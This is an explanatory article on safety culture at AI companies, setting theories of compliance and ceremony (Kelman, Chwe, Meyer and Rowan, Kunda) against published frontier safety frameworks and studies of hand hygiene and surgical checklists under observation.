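# Safety culture and compliance with published safety frameworks at AI companies

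## Strong cultures, ceremonies and AI safety frameworks

Safety culture means the shared assumptions and habits that govern how an organisation treats danger, including in situations that no rule covers. The term began in the nuclear industry and spread to railways, oil platforms and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of those companies publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks such as AI help with biological weapons. It names the dangerous abilities a model might acquire, the safeguards required for each and the people who decide.

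Outsiders can read AI companies' published safety frameworks and watch some of the ceremonies that surround them. A ceremony is any repeated, visible act that displays what an organisation values, such as a sign-off meeting, an all-staff announcement or the release of a safety report. Outsiders find it much harder to see why staff comply. Some employees may have internalised caution, meaning they would take care to avoid danger even without a rule, an audience or a penalty. Others may show only visible conformity, meaning they do what a rule or a group expects because others see, reward or enforce it.

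### The claim and its pedigree

Management writers often claim that organisations with strong cultures use ceremonies and policies to spread those cultures, and so secure the group's compliance. General reference works repeat the claim. One of them cites a source that its own editors flag as a predatory publication (one that charges authors and does little review), but the idea also has better sources.

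*Corporate Cultures: The Rites and Rituals of Corporate Life* (1982), by the education professor Terrence Deal and the management consultant Allan Kennedy, argued that the most successful American companies generate a strong internal culture, with IBM and Procter & Gamble among its cases. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary, shared values and goals hold such a company together, and "rituals" and "heroes" reinforce them. The book was part of a wave of popular books whose general theme, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997), was that managers can improve performance by shaping culture.

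In 1989 the management scholar Charles O'Reilly described culture as a mechanism for social control. He compared organisations from cults and religious bodies to business firms, and traced commitment in all of them to the same techniques. Members take a series of small steps, each of which commits them further. Managers use symbolic acts to help employees interpret their reasons for working. Fellow workers give consistent cues about what matters, and recognition and approval serve as rewards. A single sign-off meeting for a new AI model could involve all four techniques.

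O'Reilly was writing about commitment as well as control, and the popular version of the claim conflates them. *Birds of a Feather* (Van den Steen and Li, 2020) distinguishes the two. Most definitions of corporate culture centre on shared beliefs and values, whereas norms help to make culture a means of control. How one leads to the other needs investigation. A company could effectively enforce careful behaviour among people who privately think the danger is exaggerated.

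### What makes a culture strong

A culture is strong when people across the organisation share its norms and hold them intensely. *Parsing organizational culture* (Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues, 2014) treats agreement and intensity separately, because an organisation can have either without the other. If subgroups care deeply about different things, the result is "warring factions". If members understand what top management values but don't strongly approve or disapprove of it, the culture is "vacuous". *Leading by Leveraging Culture* (Chatman and Cha, 2003) describes vacuous cultures as the more common of the two and attributes this to fashion and lip service. An AI company would have this kind of culture if all its employees could recite its safety framework but none would make a personal sacrifice to defend it.

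A strong culture doesn't necessarily have good norms. In a classic study of Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, which Chatman and Cha retell, workers settled among themselves how much each person should produce, and shunned colleagues who did too much as readily as those who did too little. A strong culture also doesn't have to make people behave alike. Chatman and colleagues give the example of Intel, where an intensely held norm of "constructive confrontation" produced constant argument. So loud disagreement over a model's release could be a sign that an AI company has a strong safety culture, and a smooth sign-off could mean that its culture is vacuous.

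Outsiders have trouble measuring how strong a company's culture is. John Kotter and James Heskett rated the cultures of 207 large firms by asking outside observers three questions, including whether the firm had made its values known through a creed and tried to get managers to follow it. Chatman and colleagues report that Jesper Sørensen, in a later reanalysis, pointed out that such answers do not directly measure agreement inside the firm. An AI company with a long published framework would do well on the creed question whatever its staff believed.

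### Three levels and three motives

Chatman and Cha illustrate the psychology with an anecdote. Jennifer Chatman was shopping for shoes at Nordstrom, a department store known for customer service. A salesman named Lance showed her nine pairs, but none were right. As she was leaving, his colleague Howard offered to call other branches. He found the shoes at Macy's, a competitor, and had them sent to her home overnight at Nordstrom's expense. Afterwards she overheard Howard tell Lance, "You really let us down," although Howard was not his boss.

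In *Organizational Culture*, the psychologist Edgar Schein (1990) distinguished three levels of culture. Artefacts are whatever a visitor can observe, including the dress code, company records, statements of philosophy, annual reports and Howard's telephone calls. Espoused values are what members say they care about, which a researcher can collect from interviews and charters. At Nordstrom, that would be outstanding service. Basic assumptions, the deepest level, are beliefs that members take for granted, usually unconsciously. Howard may have assumed that one salesman's lost customer is a failure of the whole floor.

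Schein found artefacts "palpable but hard to decipher accurately", and he insisted that nobody can presume a culture's strength from its surface. To reach a culture's underlying assumptions, an investigator has to spend time inside the organisation, look for inconsistencies between what people claim and what they do, and work with insiders who want to help. In this scheme, an AI company's published framework is an artefact that records espoused values. Schein added that a group needs some stability and common history before it can form a culture, and that an organisation with frequent turnover may have no overarching one. This condition matters for young companies that are hiring fast.

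The overheard reproach is better evidence about Nordstrom than the free delivery, since Howard did not know that a customer was listening. It still leaves Lance's motives open. Suppose that he tries harder the next time. Herbert Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, separated three processes that could explain it:

- Compliance: Lance rings the other stores to win approval or avoid a penalty, because Howard or a manager will find out.
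- Identification: he does it because he values being a Nordstrom salesman, and this is what Nordstrom salesmen do.
- Internalisation: he does it because it fits his own values. He thinks that a customer deserves the help.

Lance makes the same telephone call in each case, but the conditions under which he will keep making it differ. Kelman (2006) describes these conditions in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, a retrospective on the model. Behaviour based on compliance appears only when the person with power over rewards can observe it, directly or indirectly. Behaviour based on identification continues without surveillance, but only while the person has the relationship or role in mind, so Lance might drop the habit if he moved to another shop. Internalised behaviour tends to appear whenever the underlying values are relevant to the matter at hand.

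Kelman tested the prediction on Black first-year college students, who heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful (in control of rewards and punishments), attractive, credible or, in the control condition, none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one when the speaker could see their answers, one when they only had him in mind, and one when neither was the case. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change of attitude only when he could see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed a change as long as they had him in mind, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed one even when neither condition held. Kelman's earlier experiment on schoolchildren's views of comic books had a similar result. Strong instructions and an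 assured reward produced the most conformity in the children's essays, but children with more freedom changed their private opinions more.

These questionnaires were about a single message, which is very different from working under a safety policy for years. The model also suggests two difficulties in judging a company. First, identification falls between conviction and display. An engineer may take care when alone because they see being careful as part of working at this company, and stop after changing jobs. Second, Kelman allowed that competing values and the demands of the situation can override internalised values, so an engineer who gives way to a launch deadline may have had real convictions. An act of caution that required a sacrifice and was unlikely to be noticed is better evidence about an engineer's convictions than a lapse under pressure.

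### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on that year's explosion at Chernobyl. It defined the term in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. INSAG divided safety culture into a framework for which management is responsible and the response of staff at all levels to that framework. It held that good practices are not sufficient if people apply them mechanically.

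The advisers expected everyone to read this and reply, "But this is what we do already", so they added questions for interviews with staff. Do people follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available? Do they stop and think when something unforeseen happens? Do they suggest improvements unprompted, and do their peers respect a good attitude to safety?

Chernobyl shows why obeying rules is not enough to ensure safety. Soviet experts at first blamed the operators for breaking procedures, including a ban on running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of thermal power. In a 1992 review for the IAEA, INSAG reported that no such ban had existed, although it should have. On the night of the accident, the operators could not raise the reactor to the 700 megawatts planned for their test, so they went ahead at 200. Some commentators later defended this decision because normal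 procedures did not forbid it, but INSAG criticised the staff because they "did not stop and think". The failure went well beyond the control room. In 1983, another plant had discovered that a fault in the control rods could increase the reaction at the moment of shutdown, but the fault was not corrected.

INSAG concluded that the Chernobyl accident resulted from deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organisations. It made this judgement with hindsight, and the same review gave more weight than before to the reactor's physical defects. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, notes that safety culture has no universal definition and lists several, including "the way we do things around here", which is close to Deal and Kennedy's phrase for corporate culture in general.

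### The parts of a safety framework

AI companies began writing their own frameworks in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve in its December 2025 edition, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Most started as voluntary commitments, though laws now require some developers to have one.

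A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. A company runs evaluations to find out whether a new model has reached a threshold. It might compare how novices perform with and without the model, and it has to draw out the model's full ability, since a weak test could make the model seem safer than it is.

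If the model crosses the threshold, the company applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Others limit what users can get from the model, for example with filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. The remaining parts of the framework set out who makes decisions and who is told about them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of how harm could occur. Companies variously promise board oversight, outside review and published results.

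All twelve documents describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting a model's development in eight. Even a complete framework leaves much to judgement. Someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help, often when a launch depends on the decision.

The ceremonies have grown up around these decisions. The public record that accompanies Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) contains a good range of them:

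- new versions of the policy, with a log of changes, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.3 in May 2026
- threshold declarations, such as the statement in February 2026 that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research
- Risk Reports on the company's deployed models
- a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, with announcements when the company meets them
- regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, which may also request outside review of the Risk Reports
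- public admissions of lapses, such as a set of evaluations in 2024 that finished three days late

These ceremonies can be useful, since a briefing can inform the people who attend it, but they are hard for outsiders to interpret. When Anthropic admitted the late evaluations, it also lengthened the permitted interval from three months to six, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A reader may see this as candour or as a company changing its rule to match its practice.

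### Conviction and display

Cautious staff and merely conforming staff run the same evaluations and attend the same meetings on an ordinary day. Their behavior should differ in five situations, some of which INSAG's questions touch on.

| Situation | If staff have internalised caution | If staff show visible conformity |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is silent | They stop and raise the danger anyway | They carry on, since nothing forbids it |
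| Compliance is expensive | They often accept the delay or the lost revenue | They look for the cheapest reading of the rule |
| Nobody is watching | They take the same care | They take less care |
| The rule can be relaxed | They ask whether the danger has lessened | They relax as soon as the rule allows |
| Someone brings bad news | They want the details and act on them | They treat the messenger as the problem |

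The question for any sign-off, survey result or resignation at an AI company is therefore what we would observe differently if the staff believed in caution rather than only displaying it.

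## Theories of how ceremony secures compliance

Suppose an AI company holds a sign-off meeting before it releases a model. Twelve team leads confirm in turn, in front of each other, that their share of the safety evaluations is complete, and all twelve have done the work. Four theories from management studies, game theory and sociology might explain why they complied, and none requires the team leads to believe that the model could be dangerous.

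### Approval from colleagues

A manager who controls people by formal means has to write down the conduct she wants, check whether people follow it, and reward or punish them. She can't write a rule for every case or watch everyone at once. O'Reilly thought culture could guide people where formal controls don't reach, and he and Jennifer Chatman developed the account further in 1996. Chatman and Cha focused on shared norms, which they defined as standards that members of a group regard as legitimate and use to judge whether behaviour is appropriate. A norm differs from a rule in that the members themselves uphold it.

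People who work side by side notice what their colleagues do and care what those colleagues think of them, so they adjust their behavior in response to a compliment or a raised eyebrow. Newcomers copy what they see, and soon people follow the norm even when no manager is present. The sign-off meeting intensifies this pressure because a team lead who skipped two tests would have to admit it, or lie, in front of eleven people whose respect she wants.

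Colleagues can only reward what they value and can recognise. If they admire fast launches, they put the same pressure on anyone who asks for more time. Most of them may also know too little about another team's work to tell a thorough evaluation from a weak one, in which case they will approve of both.

### Common knowledge

Two co-workers are riding home on a crowded bus, one near the front and one near the back. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. If the man at the back doubts that his co-worker heard the shout, he stays on the bus. He also stays on if he saw her hear it but doubts that she saw him hear it, because she may then stay on. If their eyes meet during the shout, both get off.

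Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, used this example to explain what ceremonies do. Eye contact gives the two riders common knowledge, meaning that each knows about the invitation, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows this too, and so on. They need it because they face a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if enough others do. A ceremony gives a large group something close to eye contact. Chwe makes the same distinction with email. People who receive an open copy can see who else received the message, while people who receive a blind copy of the same message can't. If the AI company sent its safety policy to each employee separately, all of them might read it and still wonder whether anyone else had, a doubt that the sign-off meeting removes among the team leads.

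Chwe treats obedience as a coordination problem too. He quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that if each member of a group believes that all the others will obey a supposed superior, all of them will obey. By this logic, twelve team leads could follow a framework that none of them believes in, because each expects the other eleven to follow it. People can also wrongly believe that few others share their view. In a 1972 survey that Chwe cites, 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent thought that most white people in their area did. Similarly, most employees at an AI company might be worried while each thinks that few colleagues are.

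A puzzle in the book shows how much this can matter. Four people would each join a collective action if at least three people, including themselves, took part. They could be engineers, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, who privately think a launch should wait.

Suppose four engineers are each willing to object to a launch, but only if at least three of them will object. If they sit in a square and each talks frankly only to the two neighbours, every engineer knows of three willing people, including themselves, yet nobody objects. Ana knows that Ben is willing, but she has never spoken to Carla, who sits on Ben's other side. If Carla were unwilling, Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Ana. Ana therefore can't count on Ben, and the others reason the same way about their own neighbours. The outcome changes if the same number of conversations is arranged so that Ana, Ben and Carla all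 talk to one another and Dev talks only to Carla. Ana, Ben and Carla then object, because each knows that the other two are willing and that those two know this about each other.

The engineers' private opinions were the same in both offices, but an outsider who heard silence from the first and protest from the second would probably conclude, wrongly, that the second staff cared more. A meeting of the whole company could have put the four in the same position as the engineers in the second office, so a ceremony can help dissenters as well as managers. Chwe cites the anthropologist Abner Cohen's observation that Friday prayer in Islam can show allegiance to the political order or be an ideal occasion to start a rebellion.

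Common knowledge helps less when people would rather leave a job to others, whatever those others do. Chwe calls this a free-rider problem and distinguishes it from coordination. If every team lead hopes that another team will run the slow biology tests, a ceremony will only make their reluctance public, and the company will need penalties or rewards. Chwe's statistics come from American television, where companies selling products that people want more when others buy them will pay extra per viewer to advertise on popular programmes. This is good evidence that audiences care about what other people have seen, but an engineer deciding whether to report a failed test is in a very different situation.

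### Legitimacy and decoupling

The sign-off meeting may also exist for the benefit of people who never attend it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because society regards them as the mark of a responsible organisation. They called such beliefs "myths", meaning that people take the value of these structures for granted, whether or not anyone has shown that they work.

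Meyer and Rowan argue that the law, the professions and public opinion determine what structures a proper organisation should have. An organisation that adopts these structures gains legitimacy, which helps it raise money, recruit and survive, while one that omits them looks negligent. Their examples include No Smoking signs, which protect a building's owners from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. They also describe econometric analyses that nobody reads or believes, but which reassure investors beforehand and let managers argue that they were prudent if the plan fails.

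General rules fit particular jobs badly, and following them to the letter costs money. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations resolve this conflict by decoupling, which means separating their formal structure from their daily work. Managers delegate the work to professionals and seldom inspect it. They also describe goals in terms that are easy to satisfy. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients, which is easier to demonstrate than curing them. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often go along with this because they also find it easier to accept a credential than to investigate the work behind it.

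Safety frameworks fit Meyer and Rowan's account of ceremony quite well. Once most leading developers have one, a company without one looks reckless, so even an indifferent company has a reason to hold the sign-off meeting. It may not have a reason to run good tests. Meyer and Rowan expected close control of work where buyers can judge the product, and loose control where they can't. A government can inspect a car and condemn it more easily than it can condemn a school leaver's education. An AI company does both kinds of work. Its customers soon find out whether a model writes usable code, but hardly anyone can tell whether an evaluation for biological danger caught everything it should have. If the theory is right, decoupling, the gap between formal policy and actual practice, should be worse on the safety side than on the product side.

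Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory and closed with hypotheses for others to test. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) later studied 17 multinational corporations, drawing on 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, some gaps were intentional and others emerged unintentionally. An outsider who finds a gap between an AI company's framework and its practice has therefore found something important, but the gap alone does not show that the company is cynical.

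A company can also do everything that its policy requires and still miss the point of the policy. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that scholars had concentrated on only one form of decoupling:

- Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between what an organisation promises and what it does. The framework requires a test before release, and the team skips it.
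- Means–ends decoupling is a gap between what an organisation does and what this is supposed to achieve. The team runs the test exactly as written, but the test can't detect the danger.

Bromley and Powell connected the change to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which press organisations to bring their practice into line with their policies. An auditor can establish that a test took place much more easily than that it made anyone safer. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that researchers studying corporate social responsibility need to examine how companies' programmes affect society and the environment, as well as whether companies carry them out.

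The two forms of decoupling suggest different motives. A team that secretly skips a required test probably doesn't think the test matters, while a team that faithfully runs a useless test may care a great deal and have nothing better to run. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, questioned how scholars were using the concept. Stretching it is risky because any honest failure could then count as decoupling. For an AI company, it is more useful to find out whether the team ever tries to check if its test works.

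### Irony and its limits

The sociologist Gideon Kunda spent time among the engineers of a large American high-technology company that management writers admired for its culture. *Engineering Culture* (Kunda, 2006, a revised edition of the 1992 book) describes their meetings, rituals and everyday conversation. Managers presented the company as informal, flexible and rewarding of initiative. Kunda thought they were exercising "normative control", an attempt to govern employees' work by shaping their thoughts and feelings. In a 1995 summary of the book, he set his study against two grand stories, one in which such a culture drives employees to peaks of performance and fulfilment, and one in which it disguises tyranny.

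Many of the engineers fitted neither story, because they performed the expected commitment with irony. The sociologist W. Richard Scott, in his endorsement of the book, noted that employees were often aware of the manipulation and kept their distance from the official ideology, but that it still affected them. A team lead at our sign-off meeting might joke about the speeches and then stay until midnight to finish the tests.

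Fleming and Spicer (2003), in *Working at a Cynical Distance*, compared three ways to understand employees' cynicism about company culture. Managers tend to treat it as a defect to correct. Humanist critics treat it as a way for employees to protect their real selves from the company. On the third view, cynical employees privately reject the culture but keep performing it, and feeling free inside may even make performing it easier. If so, both a leaked chat log full of jokes about safety training and sincere speeches about safety would be weak evidence of how well anyone ran the tests.

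Other critics worried more about culture programmes succeeding than failing. *Strength is ignorance; slavery is freedom* (Willmott, 1993) takes its title from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and criticises *In Search of Excellence* (1982), a bestseller by the consultants Tom Peters and Robert Waterman. Peters and Waterman had written of the best-run companies that "you either buy into their norms or you get out". *Renewing Strength* (Willmott, 2003) returns to the argument and explains that employees arrive with loyalties of their own, so an attempt to strengthen a culture may produce only "cynical, calculative compliance". But Willmott thought success would be worse, because managers would choose the values, call obedience to them autonomy, and leave less room for any others.

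The case for allowing dissent extends to safety at AI companies, because developers are still working out what is dangerous. Few people want the operators of a nuclear reactor to openly debate whether radiation matters, but that danger is already well understood. An AI company's framework lists the dangers that its writers thought of, and an employee who believes they missed one is dissenting from it. If the culture treats doubts about the policy as disloyalty, the company will lose that employee's warning. Intel's norm of confrontation suggests that a strong culture can allow argument, though Willmott could fairly ask whether it allows argument about the core values themselves.

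Some readers have complained that Willmott exaggerated the power of culture and neglected resistance to it. Fleming, in *Down with Big Brother!*, found resistance implicit in Willmott's article. Willmott's reference to calculating employees supports this reading.

### When conformity becomes conviction

People who begin by conforming may end up believing, and O'Reilly's small steps can lead to this change. For example, an engineer might run her first safety tests because a checklist requires it. Later she explains the tests to a new colleague and defends them to an impatient product manager. Then a model does something in testing that alarms her, and after that she would run the tests even without the checklist. Kelman's identification, in which people act from attachment to a role, could be a stage between conforming and believing.

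Meyer and Rowan emphasized myth, but they allowed that ceremony can also produce real commitment. They wrote that people who take part in displays of morale also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". They argued that the resulting good faith is "in no way fraudulent" and may be the best way to get real effort from people whose formal instructions don't suit the job.

These people may become committed to the organisation's reputation rather than to safety. In the same passage, their informal efforts keep the work running smoothly and spare the organisation public embarrassment. An engineer could sincerely believe in her company's good name and hide a failed test to protect it. Practice can also weaken conviction, since someone who has run a hundred tests without finding anything may stop expecting to find a problem. Outsiders therefore need to know when the evidence was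 gathered, because a company whose staff were only conforming in one year may have convinced staff three years later, or the reverse.

### Five situations that separate the explanations

In the sign-off meeting, the framework specifies which tests to run, the schedule allows time for them, colleagues are watching, nobody is proposing to change the policy, and the results are reassuring. Under these conditions, a team lead will confirm that her tests are complete whether she fears the model, wants her colleagues' respect, expects everyone else to comply, is thinking of regulators, or finds the whole exercise faintly ridiculous. Observing more meetings like this one would do little to show why team leads comply.

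Visible conformity depends partly on these conditions. Removing them one at a time gives the five tests: the rule doesn't cover the situation, compliance is burdensome, nobody is watching, the rule can be relaxed, and someone brings bad news.

Suppose a new model shows a worrying ability that no threshold mentions. The company gains no legitimacy by stopping, because outsiders aren't checking for this ability, but staff who fear the danger still have a reason to stop. Staff who carry on may be indifferent to the danger or may have failed to recognise it, so their response reflects their expertise as well as their motives.

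The expense a company accepts for a precaution can indicate whether its staff believe in it. A company that is only displaying caution should stop when the expense exceeds the value of the approval, legitimacy or protection it gains. People who believe in the precaution should be willing to spend more, though they have limits too. The strength of this evidence depends on who bears the cost and whether they had a choice. A delay that a regulator orders may be extremely expensive and reveal nothing about what the staff believe.

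One test of why employees comply is whether they still do so when no one is watching. Peer approval should affect only conduct that colleagues can see, and compliance in Kelman's sense depends on surveillance. The test can't distinguish conviction from identification, since both outlast surveillance. It is also hard to carry out, because investigators can't observe unwatched conduct without watching it themselves.

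Chwe recounts that in 1977 the Egyptian president, Anwar el-Sadat, tried to raise the price of bread, which had been constant for many years, and major riots followed. Later the government made the loaves gradually smaller and mixed cheap corn flour into the wheat. People could notice the change in their own loaf, but they couldn't be sure how many others had noticed. An AI company can likewise amend its framework in public, or leave the text alone and let the tests get shorter. Staff who are convinced of the framework's value might support a public amendment if they had learned that a rule was useless, but they would have more trouble explaining why nobody mentioned the shorter tests.

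Bad news threatens the good faith that a decoupled organisation depends on. Meyer and Rowan, following the sociologist Erving Goffman, described how people preserve that faith through avoidance, discretion and overlooking. An engineer who reports that a key evaluation doesn't work does none of these. If her managers ask why she raised it in front of everyone, Willmott's objection begins to seem true of the company. Outsiders can seldom tell what happened in such cases, because managers and the employees who report problems usually disagree about it.

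### A worked example with invented numbers

An observer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to judge how strongly a particular act indicates that staff are convinced rather than only conforming. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between how probable the act would be if they were convinced and how probable it would be if they were only conforming. All numbers below are invented for illustration.

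The observer starts with a probability of 0.50 that the staff are convinced rather than conforming. She then sees them follow a published procedure, which convinced staff would do with probability 0.95 and conforming staff with probability 0.85. Her new probability that they are convinced is (0.95 × 0.50) ÷ (0.95 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.50), or 0.475 ÷ 0.900, which is about 0.53, so she has learned almost nothing.

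Next she sees the company either accept an expensive delay that nobody forced on it, or keep to a delay that it had already promised in public and would have been embarrassed to abandon.

| What the observer sees | Probability if staff are convinced | Probability if staff only conform | Her belief that staff are convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff follow a published procedure | 0.95 | 0.85 | rises from 0.50 to 0.53 |
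| The company then accepts an unforced, costly delay | 0.60 | 0.15 | rises from 0.53 to 0.82 |
| Or it keeps to a delay already promised in public | 0.80 | 0.50 | rises from 0.53 to 0.64 |

Both kinds of staff are more likely to keep a promised delay than to volunteer one. Keeping a promised delay is weaker evidence that a company cares about safety than volunteering one, because a company that cares only about its reputation will often keep its word.

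The observer would need to see about twelve or thirteen more procedures followed to learn as much as she did from the one unforced delay, assuming each is independent evidence, which is rarely true. If the same checklist and auditor are responsible for all of them, the thirteenth adds very little to the first. A breach is far more informative. If the staff had ignored the procedure, which has probability 0.05 under conviction and 0.15 under conformity, her belief would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.25. If the company had launched instead of making the unforced delay, her belief would have fallen from 0.53 to 0.34.

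Her starting point also matters, because people who agree on every fact could still disagree about the company. A sceptic who began at 0.20 and saw both the procedure and the unforced delay would reach only 0.53, while an admirer who began at 0.80 and saw the same would reach 0.95.

The most disputable number is 0.15, the chance that merely conforming staff would accept the unforced delay. Suppose the company announces the delay in a press release and wins praise from customers and legislators. Accepting the delay for show now brings a benefit, so the observer might raise the figure to 0.40. The same delay would then raise her estimate from 0.53 to 0.63, a slightly smaller increase than the promised delay produced.

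## Experiments and field measurements of people watched and unwatched

The worked example used invented probabilities for how convinced and conforming staff would behave. Researchers have collected real figures in hospitals, banks and laboratories by recording what people do when somebody is watching and when nobody seems to be. Some of the best figures are about hand washing. Few people on a hospital ward dispute the reason for it, staff have to do it many times a shift, and a dispenser can count it.

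### Hand washing in sight of an auditor

Hospitals check hand hygiene by sending an auditor to a ward to count how often staff clean their hands when they should. Staff may clean their hands more often while the auditor is there. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after Western Electric's Hawthorne plant.

Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) measured how auditors' presence affected hand hygiene on two organ transplant wards. For eight months, an electronic system recorded every use of soap and hand rub and tracked the auditors' movements. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* compares the dispensers that an auditor could see with those out of sight at the same moment. Staff used each visible dispenser 3.75 times an hour and each of the others 1.48 times. In the few minutes before the auditor arrived, staff had used each of the visible dispensers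 only 1.50 times an hour, so the auditors hadn't simply arrived at busy moments.

If use of the dispensers out of the auditor's sight shows what staff would have done anyway, about six in ten of the hand cleanings near an auditor happened because the auditor was there. The rate rose in the corridors but didn't change significantly inside the patients' rooms, where staff touch the patients.

Other hospitals have found similar gaps. Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, in *Out of sight, out of mind*, had auditors openly observe two transplant wards for an hour at a time and found that the improvement in hand hygiene did not last beyond the first hour after they left. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes an intensive care unit in São Paulo where sensors also detected when staff should have cleaned their hands. The sensors and human observers recorded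 similar figures when used together, so the equipment is unlikely to explain the much lower figure without observers, though the sensors also ran at night. In Berlin, *Compliance with antiseptic hand rub use in intensive care units* (2006) compared a period when staff did not know they were being observed with one the researchers had announced in advance.

| Setting | Measure | Unwatched | Watched |
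|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant wards (Srigley and colleagues) | Uses per dispenser per hour | 1.48 | 3.75 |
| Transplant wards (Vaisman and colleagues) | Uses per hour in the room nearest the auditor | 3.98 | 9.86 |
| Intensive care, São Paulo | Share of occasions on which staff cleaned their hands | 40% | 65% |
| Intensive care, Berlin | Share of occasions on which staff used hand rub | 29% | 45% |

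These gaps may be compliance in Kelman's sense, which lasts only as long as the surveillance, or they may come from forgetting. A nurse who sincerely believes in hand hygiene may forget it on a busy shift, and the sight of an auditor may remind her. Researchers can't tell from dispenser use whether a nurse needed a reminder or wanted to avoid a reprimand. An engineer who runs more careful tests during an outside evaluator's visit could likewise be trying to impress the evaluator or paying closer attention than usual. Testing a reminder that involves no observer, such as a message on a screen, would help separate the two explanations.

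Berlin's first period used covert measurement, which means recording what people do without their knowledge. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* lists earlier comparisons between open and covert observers. Before 2009, open observers recorded compliance 7 to 16 percentage points higher than covert ones. After the "Five Moments for Hand Hygiene", a list of the occasions that call for hand cleaning, became standard that year, the difference was 30 to 34 points. These ranges come from only a handful of studies, and the hospitals differed. One possible reason for the increase is that a precise standard teaches staff what an auditor is looking for. A detailed safety framework might have the same effect on staff at AI companies.

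Hospital staff soon recognize covert observers. Infection-control staff interviewed for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* described a nurse who saw them arrive and went to warn her colleagues in another room: "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands." Some hospitals recruited students as observers instead, but staff recognized them after about a month. Clinical staff complained that auditors often could not see them when they did clean their hands.

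### Checklists complete on paper

Many safety systems rely on forms that staff fill in about their own work, rather than on an auditor who watches it. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) compared such forms with what researchers observed in 142 operations at a children's hospital, where surgical teams had to go through thirteen checklist items before the first incision. The hospital's records showed this part of the checklist as completed in all 142 operations. The observers saw no team complete every item, and teams carried out four of the thirteen on average.

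Levy and colleagues blamed the hospital for introducing and explaining the checklist badly, rather than accusing the teams of lying. A later project gives their diagnosis some support. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014), which Levy co-wrote, described a hospital where teams used the checklist at an acceptable rate but often failed to complete all of it. ECRI (2014), a nonprofit that advises hospitals on patient safety, reported that adherence there rose from 30 to 96 per cent over two years. Managers had expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had never specified the surgeon's role. They then involved staff in adapting the checklist to the hospital, clarified its definitions and standardised how teams went through it.

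Trained observers in the operating room recorded these later figures, so part of the improvement may have been a Hawthorne effect. But observers were also present at the start, when adherence was poor, so their presence can't explain why adherence rose so far.

In other hospitals, most people interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* said that teams reviewed the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said colleagues marked it complete when it was not. Their accounts were similar across regions and professions.

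The same gap could appear at an AI company that requires engineers to sign a statement that each dangerous-capability evaluation is complete. One engineer might sign to hide a test she skipped. Another might sign because she thinks running the test once is enough, when its designers meant her to keep trying different prompts until she found the full extent of the model's ability. Both statements are false, but the second engineer would probably improve if someone explained the test to her. An investigator who found the gap should therefore ask what the engineers thought they were signing before judging whether they cared.

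### Walking in step, swearing an oath, signing a form

Managers hope that ceremonies, unlike audits, will change how people feel about the group and its leaders. The management scholar Scott Wiltermuth tested one ingredient of many ceremonies, moving in time with other people, in experiments published as *Synchrony and Destructive Obedience*. According to Medical Xpress (2012), he randomly assigned 70 people to walk in step behind an experimenter, to walk out of step, or simply to walk with the experimenter. Those who walked in step felt closer to the experimenter afterwards.

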